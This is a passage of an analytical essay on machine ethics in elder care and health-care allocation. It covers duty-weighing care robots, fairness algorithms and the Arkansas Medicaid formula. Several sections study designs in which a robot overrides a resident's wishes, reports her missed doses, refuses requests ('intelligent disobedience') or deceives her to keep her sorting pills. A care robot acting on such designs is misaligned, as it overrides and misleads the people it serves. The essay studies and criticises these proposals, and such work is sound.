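Even if people have chosen a rule fairly and a machine applies it well, it is unclear whether a patient can trust the machine or only rely on it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins follow the philosopher Annette Baier in distinguishing trust from reliance by the feeling of betrayal when trust is broken. People don't usually think that objects have intentions, so objects can't betray them. On this view, people can therefore rely on a robot but cannot trust it.

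Pointing out that people feel betrayed by machines is a weak reply, because the feeling may not be warranted. Neely, in Poulsen and colleagues, has a better one. When people decide whether to trust a person, they consider how that person grew up and which moral code they adopted. They could similarly decide whether to trust an advanced machine by considering who made it and why, what it was programmed to do, and how far it can change. This gives good grounds for confidence, though it seems to be confidence in the makers as much as in the machine.

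The distinction matters in practice because designers can make a robot seem trustworthy. Poulsen would make care robots sociable, since social cues affect whether people trust them, as long as this doesn't deceive people about the robot's ethics. The Andersons think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them. Rosas would let a care robot imitate feelings, and says this is not deception if the robot really follows ethical principles. The Andersons seem to have the better case when the person has dementia. A resident who thinks the robot is fond of her may tell it things, or put up with things, that she wouldn't if she saw it as equipment, and its ethical principles don't make her belief true.

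A proposal from 2025 would place trust in teams of humans and robots instead of in the robot alone. The idea suits transplantation quite well. Ruth has probably never thought about the sorting software. If she trusts anything, it is a service made up of the committee that chose the rule, the analysts who check the predictions, the surgeons and the program. That service can betray her in a way that the program cannot, for example if its staff found an error that had cost her a kidney and kept quiet about it. (Whether patients themselves draw these distinctions is a question for surveys.)

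A risk of the proposal is that a hospital could call a language model and the official who signs its decisions a "team", and patients would then trust people who do nothing to earn it. One test is whether anyone in the team could notice that Ruth was in the wrong place on the list and move her. If nobody could, she would be relying on the machine alone.

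## Care robots built to weigh duties to one person

Most attempts to build a robot that acts in someone's best interests start with the case of a person refusing medicine, which is simple enough to program. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson have worked on this case since the mid-2000s, and other researchers have since tried quite different designs. The designs differ most in who decides how much the person's wishes should count: ethicists, the care home, the robot's designers or the person herself.

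### From pleasure to duties

The Andersons named one of their early programs Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It gave moral advice but did not control a robot. According to the philosopher Misselhorn's *Machine Ethics in Care*, a user listed the possible actions and the people each would affect, then estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person, from −2 to +2, and how likely it was. Jeremy picked the action with the best balance of pleasure over suffering. Its weakness was that a user might play down the harm to others of something she wanted to do.

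Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, a 2005 design, would have replaced guesses about pleasure with measurements of the body. The robot would track its user's pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen, learn how changes in the home affected these readings, and choose whatever was likely to do most for that one person's health. It might detect an approaching heart attack. It would also collect a lot of intimate data, and Misselhorn objects that the design makes no allowance for privacy. Someone could reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of an undetected stroke to avoid being watched all day.

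The Andersons gave up on utilitarianism mainly because they worried about fairness. They turned to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that people have several duties, each binding unless a weightier one conflicts with it. Breaking a promise is usually wrong, for example, but it may be right if keeping it would hurt someone. Ross left such conflicts to intuition, but a computer needs a rule, so the Andersons set out to derive one from cases that ethicists had judged. They used three duties common in medical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy (her right to make her own decisions), avoiding harm, and doing good.

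### A refused antibiotic

In Misselhorn's example, a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. The doctor prescribed it to prevent complications, which would not be very serious, and the patient understands the risk. A nurse can accept the refusal or keep trying to persuade her. Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty, from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for a strong fulfilment.

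| Action | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Keep persuading | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Persuading scores only −1 on autonomy because nobody forces the patient to take anything. The rows add up to 0 for accepting and +1 for persuading, so a program that treated all points alike would have the nurse persist. The Andersons wanted to find out how ethicists weigh points of one kind against points of another. This kind of dilemma has 18 possible sets of scores. Given the correct answers for four of them, their program derived a rule that also gave the correct answers for the other 14.

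*Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, states the rule that a carer should challenge a patient's decision only if the patient is not capable of making a fully autonomous one and accepting her decision would harm her or deprive her of a great benefit. The patient who refuses the antibiotic knows what she is risking, so the nurse should accept her decision. The Andersons used the rule in MedEthEx, a program that advises people on ethical conflicts in medicine.

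### EthEl and the decision to notify someone

EthEl, a later prototype, applies the same three duties to decide when to remind a patient to take a tablet and when to tell a relative or a medical service that she hasn't taken it. A doctor or nurse enters the time of the dose, the worst harm that could come from missing it, how soon that harm would appear, and the greatest benefit of taking it. EthEl then recalculates the scores as the hours pass. A cruder device might call the doctor after three refusals, whatever the medicine. The Andersons also put the procedure into Nao, a talking humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall that can visit a patient, bring her tablets and notify a nurse.

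A more recent version of the system derived an explicit rule for notifying someone. Let *H*, *B* and *A* be the amounts by which one action outscores another on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The action is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

- *H* is at least 1
- *B* is at least 3
- *H* is at least −1, *B* is at least −3 and *A* is at least −1

Suppose Joan, who lives alone, refuses her noon tablet. The table applies the Andersons' rule to made-up scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

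| Situation | Notify | Don't notify | Difference | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon: she loses a small benefit | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +2, −2 | Don't notify |
| Six o'clock: she may come to some harm | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | +2, +2, −2 | Notify |
| A different tablet: no harm, but she loses a great benefit | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +4, −2 | Notify |

At noon, notifying someone satisfies none of the conditions. It gains 2 on benefit when the rule requires 3, and it loses too much autonomy for the last condition. Comparing leaving Joan alone with notifying someone reverses the differences to 0 on harm, −2 on benefit and +2 on autonomy. These satisfy the last condition, so the robot leaves her alone. By six o'clock her autonomy scores are the same, but the harm scores have changed, so the robot calls a nurse.

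The condition about harm doesn't limit how much autonomy Joan can lose. Once the doctor's figures imply some harm, the robot reports her however carefully she has thought about her refusal. This is easier to defend for a notification than for forced treatment, because a nurse who is notified can talk to her and decide to do nothing. Still, a resident who expected the robot to report her might hide her tablets. *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024), a study of AI agents for people with cognitive decline, asks whether older adults would trust an agent that might report their decline to others.

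The notification rule also works badly for decisions other than the one it was made for. In the antibiotic case it favours persuading, which is better than accepting by 2 on harm, although the MedEthEx rule favours accepting. The notification rule contradicts itself when harm and benefit conflict, as when a surgeon must amputate a leg to save a patient's life. Suppose amputating scores −1 on harm and +2 on benefit, and leaving the leg scores +1 and −2. Each action is then preferable to the other, because amputating is better by 4 on benefit and leaving the leg is better by 2 on harm. The Andersons never meant the rule for surgery, but a care robot does many jobs, and each new kind of decision would need its own cases and checks.

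### How GenEth turns verdicts into a rule

Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe *GenEth*, a program that derives such rules. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, names the features that matter, scores both actions on them and records which action is preferable. GenEth then uses *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. Each verdict provides two examples. The rule must accept the result of subtracting the other action's scores from the preferable action's, and reject the result of the reverse subtraction.

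The paper's worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. The ethicist prefers to leave him in control, which scores the same as taking over on staying in lane and 2 higher on autonomy. GenEth starts with a rule that accepts any differences in these scores, then raises its thresholds just enough to reject the reverse case (0 and −2), which it can do by requiring an autonomy difference of at least −1.

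In another case, the driver weaves in and out of his lane with nothing ahead of him. The ethicist prefers the car to take control, which scores 2 higher on staying in lane and 2 lower on autonomy than leaving the driver in control. No single pair of thresholds fits both verdicts, so GenEth tightens the old condition and adds an alternative. An action is now preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane, or if it scores no more than 1 lower on both staying in lane and autonomy. After six cases, the rule has five alternative conditions.

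Anyone can read the resulting rule, and a robot can trace its actions to particular conditions and the cases behind them. If an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and she has to name a feature she left out or use a finer scale. Anderson and Anderson chose conditions like these over a weighted sum because they had proved earlier that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact. On the scale of delegation, this method comes close to learning the weights.

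*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) applies the method to a robot's behaviour in general. The robot turns its sensor readings into perceptions, which it uses to fill in a table scoring each possible action on each duty. It then ranks the actions with the rule and carries out the top one. On this approach, even going to sleep has an ethical side, because a robot that stays fully awake uses more energy and wears out sooner. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports implementing the method in both a simulated robot and a real one.

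### A test against five ethicists

To check GenEth's rules, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 written dilemmas and compared their answers with the system's. The dilemmas concerned medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. All five ethicists matched it on 17 dilemmas, and a majority did on the other 11.

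The figure slightly overstates the agreement, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the dilemmas were also cases that GenEth had learned from. It was bound to reproduce the verdicts in those cases, so the answers show only whether other ethicists shared them. Only about 11 dilemmas tested whether the rules gave acceptable answers in new cases.

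The ethicists disagreed most over whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine, and that consensus was clearer in the other three areas. This is a sensible limit on where to use the system, but the ethicists still agreed least where a patient's wishes and her health conflict most sharply.

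Agreement among ethicists is evidence that a rule isn't eccentric, but it doesn't prove that the rule is right, because five people with similar training may share a mistake. It is also weak evidence of how well a robot would act in someone's home. The ethicists read descriptions that already contained the relevant facts, whereas a robot has to work out whether Joan swallowed the tablet or threw it away.

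Misselhorn doubts that ethicists have the authority to decide such matters for other people. She draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people reach different moral conclusions because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague and experience shapes how each person weighs values. If he is right, Joan has a strong claim to decide questions that mainly affect her, and it is paternalistic for experts to settle them without her. The Andersons later gave some weight to public opinion, but Misselhorn replies that this only adds the majority's view to the experts'. She also thinks that three duties are too few, since they may not cover dignity, privacy or play. The charge of paternalism is convincing for a religious refusal but weaker for an ordinary reminder, which Joan may have asked for because she knows she forgets.

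### A formula for autonomy

Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn built a moral reasoner that uses a weighted sum, the approach the Andersons rejected. Its four goals, from least to most important, are justice, doing good, avoiding harm and autonomy. The program estimates how far each action would serve each goal and selects the action with the highest weighted total.

Pontier and colleagues then treat autonomy in more detail than the Andersons do. *Negative autonomy* is freedom from interference, and *positive autonomy* is the ability to make a considered choice. The program scores both from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

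Autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Negative autonomy is a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity. If Joan scores 0.9 each for information, cognitive functioning and reflection, her positive autonomy is about 0.73. If an infection leaves her confused and her cognitive functioning drops to 0.2, her positive autonomy falls to about 0.16. The robot then has much less reason to defer to her refusal, even if she refuses in the same words.

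The same formula can justify coercion in the name of autonomy. A man with a severe addiction might have a positive autonomy of 0.2 and a negative autonomy of 0.9, which multiply to 0.18. If compulsory treatment would raise his positive autonomy to 0.7 but cut his negative autonomy to 0.6, the result would be 0.42, more than double. Dutch health judges have sometimes accepted short-term coercion for such reasons, and the program's decisions agreed with theirs in simulated court cases. But the 0.7 is a forecast of how well he will think later, and a carer who was too optimistic about it could justify coercing almost anyone.

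The moral reasoner also reached the same conclusions as expert ethicists in six simulations of real medical cases, but six cases are a weak test of a formula with so many adjustable numbers. A larger experiment with 153 people studied their willingness to commit crimes and used a version of the program with emotions and personality added. That version may predict people's behavior, but a care robot needs a program that can work out the right thing to do.

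### A robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, argue that no single way of behaving suits every place a care robot might work. Their solution borrows from virtue ethics, in which people are judged mainly by their character and learn to act well by observing good people. The robot's character consists of three numbers: the weights it gives to the resident's autonomy and to her wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept.

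In their computer simulation, a resident puts off a medicine reminder, then acknowledges it but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker, record the lapse for a later review, or remind her again. It has two fixed rules, which are to obey the resident and to report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. The robot may break a rule only if doing so fits its character and a database of expert opinions on similar cases supports it. All the opinions came from one care practitioner with more than ten years' experience.

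The researchers tested robots with four different characters in six cases. With insulin, where a missed dose can be fatal, all four robots alerted a care worker as soon as the resident failed to keep her word. With a painkiller and no earlier missed doses, their responses differed. The robot that put wellbeing first reminded her again and alerted a care worker after her second failure. One that valued autonomy and tolerated risk gave two further reminders and then only recorded the lapse. Another that valued autonomy but avoided risk kept reminding her, because recording the lapse was riskier than its character allowed. In the model, the seventh repeat reminder scores −0.7 for autonomy, the same as reporting her.

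Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for a robot that repeatedly asked the resident to take a painkiller. The ethicists had to take each robot's character into account, so the ratings partly measure whether the robots acted in character. For example, one ethicist marked down two robots for respecting autonomy less than their characters called for.

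The choice of the robot's character matters more than these ratings suggest, and Ramanayake and Nallur expect institutions to make that choice. A home with few night staff might prefer a robot that rarely raises the alarm, whether or not that suits the resident. Ramanayake and Nallur also warn that they deliberately simplified the system and do not intend it for real use.

### Disobedience for someone's own good

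Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a command that would put the handler in danger. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, propose a care robot that would disobey for the same reason. Their example is Mohammed, a resident with breathing problems and depression who misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch a bag, which may contain cigarettes, from another room.

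The robot's reasoning has five steps:

1. It has constant objectives, such as keeping residents healthy.
2. It works out what Mohammed wants at the moment, which is to relax.
3. It works out how he means to do so. When he turns down the chewing gum nearby and insists on the bag, the robot infers that he wants to smoke.
4. It checks this plan against its constant objectives and finds a conflict.
5. It looks for a way to resolve the conflict. It might explain why it can't bring the bag and suggest meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

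Paster and colleagues want the robot to phrase its refusal carefully, because a blunt one could worsen Mohammed's depression. They concede that he might only want a phone from the bag. Their larger concession is that the framework assumes Mohammed shares the robot's aim of keeping him healthy. The comparison with guide dogs is weak here, because Mohammed may know what smoking does to his lungs and still prefer to smoke. A blind man who steps towards a car he hasn't noticed wants to stay alive, so the dog that blocks him is doing what he wants.

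The robot might refuse because of the home's smoking ban, which also protects other residents from smoke. That would be a fair reason, but it has little to do with Mohammed's best interests. Paster and colleagues suggest testing the proposal in a simulation and in a video game where one player acts as the resident and another as the robot, but they report no results, so their work does not yet show how residents would react.

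### Deceiving someone who is sorting pills

A robot might also deceive people into doing what is good for them. Honesty isn't one of the Andersons' three duties, so a lie that kept Joan taking her medicine could score well. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 100 lay people and 22 ethics experts on a similar case, in which an older adult makes mistakes while sorting pills and gets frustrated. The survey asked whether it is acceptable to deceive the person to keep them at the task and, for comparison, whether it is acceptable to let a frustrated child win at the board game Connect Four. Lay people gave their own opinions, while the experts answered according to five ethical theories.

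In one version, the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row. Lay people were significantly less willing to accept deception in the pill task than in the game. The experts' answers showed the same pattern under utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, the ethics of care and virtue ethics, but the difference was not significant under social justice theory.

In the other version, the adult and the child had each made a single mistake, and only the ethics of care produced a significant difference. The p-value of 0.031, from an exact test for small samples, corresponds to only six experts who answered differently about the two cases, all of them stricter about the pills.

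The comparisons show that people judge deception with pills more harshly than deception in a game, but not that most people reject it. The harsher judgment makes sense, because someone who wrongly believes the pills are in order may take a dangerous dose, while a child who wins unfairly comes to no harm. A robot's designers could allow for this by adding honesty to its duties or by scoring a false belief about medicine as a harm.

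### The robot as a moral avatar

Misselhorn proposes that a care robot should weigh values as its user does. She calls such a robot a *moral avatar*, an extension of the user's moral character. Its designers would start from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which lists what people need to flourish, such as bodily health and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. They would then make the list more specific through interviews or focus groups with people who need care.

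Each user would then train her own robot by choosing between options in everyday scenarios, so the preferences would be elicited from a single person, who also lives with the result. She might decide how insistently the robot should intervene when she hasn't moved for a while, or whether it should send her medical data to a hospital. The robot would infer how she ranks her values and adjust as she corrected it, and she could overrule it at any time. Joan's robot might leave her alone at six o'clock because she puts independence above health, while a neighbour who worries about her own heart might want a call at noon.

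Some critics object that people who delegate moral decisions give up some of their autonomy. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only when its user can't, and that training it exercises the user's moral judgement. A remote-controlled robot would leave more decisions to the user, but it couldn't remind her of something she was about to forget. Other critics hold that care is about dependence and vulnerability, and that people who insist on their independence misunderstand it. Misselhorn finds this patronising towards frail people who want to run their own lives.

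An objection that is harder to answer is that people's wishes can conflict with their interests. Suppose Joan trains her robot while she is well, then becomes depressed and starts refusing her tablets. If the robot keeps to her old answers, it may hold her to values she has given up. If it learns from every refusal, it will gradually learn to help her neglect herself. Nobody can tell from her choices alone whether her values have changed or her judgement is failing. Pontier and colleagues at least include cognitive functioning in their formula, but somebody still has to assess it.

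Misselhorn partly avoids this problem by restricting the avatar to people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. The restriction is wise, but it excludes many people whose best interests are hard to determine, including those with dementia. For them, it seems safer for a robot to follow instructions they gave while well and to call a person when their current behaviour conflicts with those instructions. Nurses and families would then make the hardest judgements. They may also get them wrong, but they can ask Joan why she has stopped taking her tablets.

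### The lack of trials with residents

In no known trial from 2025 or 2026 did a robot of this kind weigh its duties to real residents. The evidence for these designs comes from questionnaires, simulations and prototypes. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications found by early 2023. They identified at least 60 broad ethical aspects, many of which involve both possible benefits and possible harms. For example, a robot might prevent neglect by relieving exhausted carers, or make care worse by taking on tasks it can't do. It might make residents less dependent on other people but leave them helpless when it breaks down. They add that nobody has yet developed adequate standards for using social robots in care.

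A useful trial would record how often the robot failed to notice a skipped dose or raised a false alarm, and whether residents took more of their prescribed doses. Researchers would also have to ask residents whether they still felt in charge of their own lives. The trial would need to run long enough for some residents to change their minds or become confused, because the designs differ most in how they would treat those residents. Tests on 28 written dilemmas or six simulated cases can't show which approach serves them best.

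## Robots and software that divide care among several people

A robot that looks after one person can spend as long as it takes persuading her to take a tablet. In a care home, doing so leaves it less time for the other residents. Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, give the example of two stroke patients who both ask one robot for help picking up a piece of bread. The robot helps the older one. Whether it should is a distributive question, and the answer depends on the rule the robot follows.

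### One robot and two residents

Suppose a home has one robot, which is free from seven to nine in the evening. Irene has dementia and wants company. She presses her call button every half hour from seven, and each visit takes 30 minutes. Samuel is unsteady on his feet. At seven, a few seconds after Irene, he calls for the robot to walk with him to the bathroom, which takes 10 minutes. At eight, again just after Irene, he calls for help with his supper, which takes 20 minutes. The robot always finishes one visit before it starts another.

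It could follow any of these rules:

- **First come, first served:** the robot takes calls in the order they arrive.
- **Greatest need:** the manager scores each kind of call out of 10, and the robot takes the highest score first. She gives the bathroom an 8, supper a 5 and company a 4.
- **Equal time:** each resident is entitled to one hour. The robot goes next to whoever has had less, settles ties by order of call, and keeps unused time for the person it belongs to.

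| Rule | Irene's minutes | Samuel's minutes | Samuel's two waits | Robot idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 90 | 30 | 30 and 40 minutes | 0 |
| Greatest need | 90 | 30 | 0 and 10 minutes | 0 |
| Equal time | 60 | 30 | 30 and 10 minutes | 30 |

Under first come, first served, Samuel waits half an hour to go to the bathroom, and he may try to walk there alone and fall. A manager who checked only the minutes would miss this, because the first two rules divide them the same way. Equal time leaves Irene alone from half past eight while the robot stands idle, because the remaining half hour is reserved for Samuel, who doesn't want it.

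The greatest-need rule works best here, but only because of the manager's scores. If the manager gave company a 9 because Irene is terrified when alone, the robot would spend the whole evening with Irene and never reach Samuel.

### A guaranteed share

A guaranteed minimum for each resident would prevent that. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm with such a guarantee for a robot that hands out help or materials to a team. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and has to find out which pays best while playing them. Here each teammate replaces a slot machine, and the payout is how well that person uses what the robot provides.

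A standard solution calculates a score for each person before every turn and picks the highest:

Score = average result so far + 2√(ln *T* / *n*)

*T* is the total number of turns and *n* is the number this person has had. The second term is a bonus for people the algorithm has little data on. In a game of 30 turns, someone who has averaged 0.6 over eight turns scores about 1.90, while someone who has averaged 0.3 over four scores about 2.14, so the weaker performer goes next. The bonus shrinks as the turns add up, and over a long enough task the algorithm hardly ever picks the people who do badly.

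Claure and colleagues therefore reserve some of the turns for each person. If two people are each guaranteed at least 25% of the turns, each cycle of four turns includes one for each person, and the scores determine who gets the other two. With a minimum of 33%, a cycle has three turns, and the scores determine who gets the one that is not reserved. At 50%, the two people alternate.

The researchers tested these minimums on 282 people who played a cooperative version of Tetris online in pairs. In each of 30 turns, the algorithm chose which partner would place the next seven pieces. Players who did worse than their partners trusted the system more when the minimum was 33% than when it was 25%. The evidence for this is fairly thin. The paper reports a p-value of 0.025 for the overall difference in trust, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.045, just under the usual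 threshold of 0.05. Trust did not differ significantly between the 50% and 25% minimums, and fairness ratings did not differ significantly across the three minimums.

Claure and colleagues expected larger guarantees to lower the teams' scores, since the better player would get fewer turns. They found no significant drop, and the median score rose. Weaker players tended to score less per turn when they had fewer turns, perhaps because they stopped trying. This suggests that a guarantee can lower a team's score less than a designer would expect.

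However, Tetris partners share a score, so a weak player gains when the strong one takes a turn, whereas Samuel gains nothing when the robot sits with Irene. The experiment can show how people react to a machine that favours their partner, but it leaves out the conflict of interests that makes it difficult to divide care among residents of a care home.

The algorithm would also need a measure of success. If the home counted glasses of water drunk, the robot would gradually spend less time with residents who drink slowly, though they may be the most at risk of dehydration. Guaranteeing each resident a minimum share of the robot's time limits this effect, but in a home with ten residents, a minimum of 5% each reserves half of that time. The guarantees also cover how often the robot comes but not when, so Samuel could get his full share and still wait too long for the bathroom.

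### Unequal shares and the people who receive them

Jung and colleagues studied how an unequal division affects the relationship between the people involved. They asked 124 people, with a median age of 21, to work in pairs to build the tallest tower they could. A robot arm handed out 20 wooden blocks one at a time, and only the person who received a block could place it. In some pairs each person got 10 blocks, and in the rest one person got 13 and the other 7.

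The participants thought the robot was watching and listening to them and giving each block to whoever could best help the team. In fact, an experimenter controlled the arm and followed a fixed order.

Pairs with unequal shares were less satisfied with their relationship, averaging 5.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.16 for the others. Their towers were not significantly shorter. One woman held out her hand for the next block, but the robot gave it to her partner. She pulled her hand back, and the two exchanged awkward smiles.

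The experiment can't show that the blocks alone caused the difference, because the researchers also paid people unequally. They gave each partner $4 in the equal condition, but $6 and $2 in the unequal one, and asked about the relationship only after paying them. They also averaged the two partners' ratings, so the result doesn't show whether the person with fewer blocks was unhappier.

The explanations people gave for the robot's behaviour may matter more for care. One participant thought the robot had favoured them for handling the blocks gently, and another thought it had responded to what the pair said. Both were wrong, because the order was fixed in advance. A resident who doesn't know the rule could as easily decide that the robot dislikes him, or that the woman next door has told it lies about him. If the home posted the rule, he could at least complain about the real reason.

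### Learning priorities from nurses

Somebody still has to set the priority scores, such as an 8 for a trip to the bathroom. Engineers can ask a manager for these numbers, or they can have software learn priorities from the decisions of experienced staff. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) reports a test of the second method on a simulated labour ward. The nurses who manage such wards usually have no software to help them. Whenever a new patient arrived, the program recommended one of six wards, a bed there and a nurse.

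The researchers mixed good recommendations with deliberately poor ones. They were wary of making the poor ones absurd, since anyone would reject an occupied bed. It takes more judgement to reject a plan that assigns the new patient to a busy nurse when a less busy one is available. The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations (88%) and rejected 112 of 127 poor ones (88%).

The program had learned enough to give sensible advice, and the nurses could usually tell when the advice was bad, but they still accepted 15 poor recommendations, roughly one in eight. That proportion could well be higher on a real ward, where people are tired and the software is nearly always right.

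The test also measured quality by the nurses' own standards, so it would not have revealed a habit they shared, such as attending first to patients who complain loudly. In a care home, the same method could probably train a machine to answer bathroom calls before requests for company, but it could not show that the staff were right about how long Irene should be left alone.

The more recent *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) describes a mathematical model that schedules nurses and robots together. It assigns nurses by skill and gives robots their tasks, while allowing for battery charge and the time people spend supervising the robots. The model counts shortages of care separately from operational burden, which is good practice because a well-charged battery could offset a missed visit in a single total. It used no staffing records or robot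 data from any hospital.

Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated robots that share staff and infrastructure, using anonymized public records and some invented attributes. Simulations like these can easily compare thousands of schedules before a hospital tries one. But they represent a delay only as a number and leave out its effects on patients, who may become frightened or try to walk to the bathroom alone.

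### Robots that run on language models

A robot that runs on a large language model could do without need scores. The home would tell it in ordinary language who had called, and the model would decide where the robot should go. Leineweber and colleagues found the argument that a robot could avoid the biases of human staff by behaving consistently, whatever a resident's age, race or gender. But a language model can learn prejudices from its training text.

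A study by Hundt and colleagues found that an existing robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races, but it used a small set of tasks that were unlike most work with people. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) later tested language models for direct discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of who someone is, on tasks closer to ordinary life. These included deciding how near a robot should come to a person, what facial expression it should show, whom it should rescue and how it should help at home. The researchers concluded that robots driven by these models risk discriminating, acting violently and breaking the law.

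Rescue and home assistance are the tasks closest to a care home's problem, because a robot that goes to one person first leaves another waiting. Tests like these can expose a bias before any resident meets the robot. As with Owen's tenancy, a home could also enter Samuel's call twice, changing only his nationality, to see whether the robot's next visit changes.

Passing this check would not prove that the robot is fair. A resident's accent or name can reveal what the description leaves out, and a supplier may replace the model a month later. The results from 2024 concern the models of that time, so a home would need to repeat the tests on the model it actually buys. (Other researchers have asked language models to choose between transplant patients, with no robot involved.)

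### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Outside the laboratory, software has divided care among thousands of people. Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, to pay for carers who help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. The state then began using a formula to set the hours. The formula divided a limited supply of care among applicants without ranking them against one another.

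Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who sued the state, describes the scoring. A nurse asked more than 280 questions about the person's health and abilities. Answers about daily tasks generally ran from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The software used the answers to put the person into one of 23 groups. Everyone in a group received the same weekly hours of care, and the nurse could no longer change the result.

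When groups are fixed, people with nearly the same score can receive very different amounts of care. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, said in remarks quoted by Slashdot that a single point could make a huge difference. Someone might gain that point because they had run a fever in the last three days, though a fever is a poor predictor of how much help a person will need to wash and dress over the following months.

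A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The group who later sued in state court said they had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. De Liban's side described people left lying in their own waste or developing bedsores because nobody came to turn them. State officials replied that a substantial share of people had gained hours, but did not produce figures for the size of the gains or losses. Without those figures, nobody could tell whether the formula had moved care towards the people who needed it most or simply cut it.

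The lawsuits also exposed errors. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that the company that installed the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the state's version and the one run by the system's founder gave different results for the same client. The state also admitted losing the data it had used to set each group's hours. The head of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

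The Arkansas case weakens the view that people remain in control as long as they set the rule, because a formula that people wrote can be as opaque to its users as one that a machine learned. Arkansas was at the lowest level of delegation, yet the state could not name anyone who understood the rule well enough to answer for it.

Officials defended the change as fairer, saying that the nurses' judgments had been open to favouritism, though recipients pointed out that the state had little evidence of it. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor behind the system, defended the formula but not the way Arkansas introduced it. In IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, he says he recommends letting existing recipients keep their hours or adjusting them gradually, and giving staff some room to change the results. Arkansas did not take his advice. He is less worried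 about complexity, and remarks that his washing machine isn't simple either. The comparison is poor because a recipient who can't follow the formula has no easy way to know whether 30 hours is correct or the result of a coding error, whereas anyone can see whether a washing machine has cleaned the clothes.

### What the courts decided in Arkansas

The courts ruled mainly on what the state had told people, and much less on how it divided care. Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old recipient, sued in federal court and won her claim that the state had not properly notified her (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016, reproduced by Justia). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the judge found the notice gave too little information about why her hours were being cut, and that the department then revised its notices. Jacobs lost her other main claim, that the state lacked ascertainable standards for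 its decisions.

Seven other recipients sued in state court in January 2017. The court temporarily stopped the state from reducing their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order. In May 2018 the lower court ruled that the state had adopted the formula without adequate public notice. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the ruling barred the agency from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule.

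The department responded with an emergency rule that used the same method. The lower court blocked the rule and held the department in contempt. In 2019, the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding and held that the department had made the emergency rule properly (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia).

The courts based these rulings on the state's failure to give proper notice. In the terms of accountability for reasonableness, they enforced publicity and did not decide whether the reasons behind the formula were good. A state that announced a harsh formula clearly enough might have satisfied the courts. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyer, describes the outcome as a court throwing the algorithm out, which was the effect for a time.

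An official at the federal Medicaid agency told Arkansas that it could not return to using nurses' discretion to set hours, because the agency would not approve a subjective method, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. That rule seems too strict. Fries's suggestion of letting staff adjust a calculated figure would have kept a common starting point while allowing a nurse to correct an obvious mistake.

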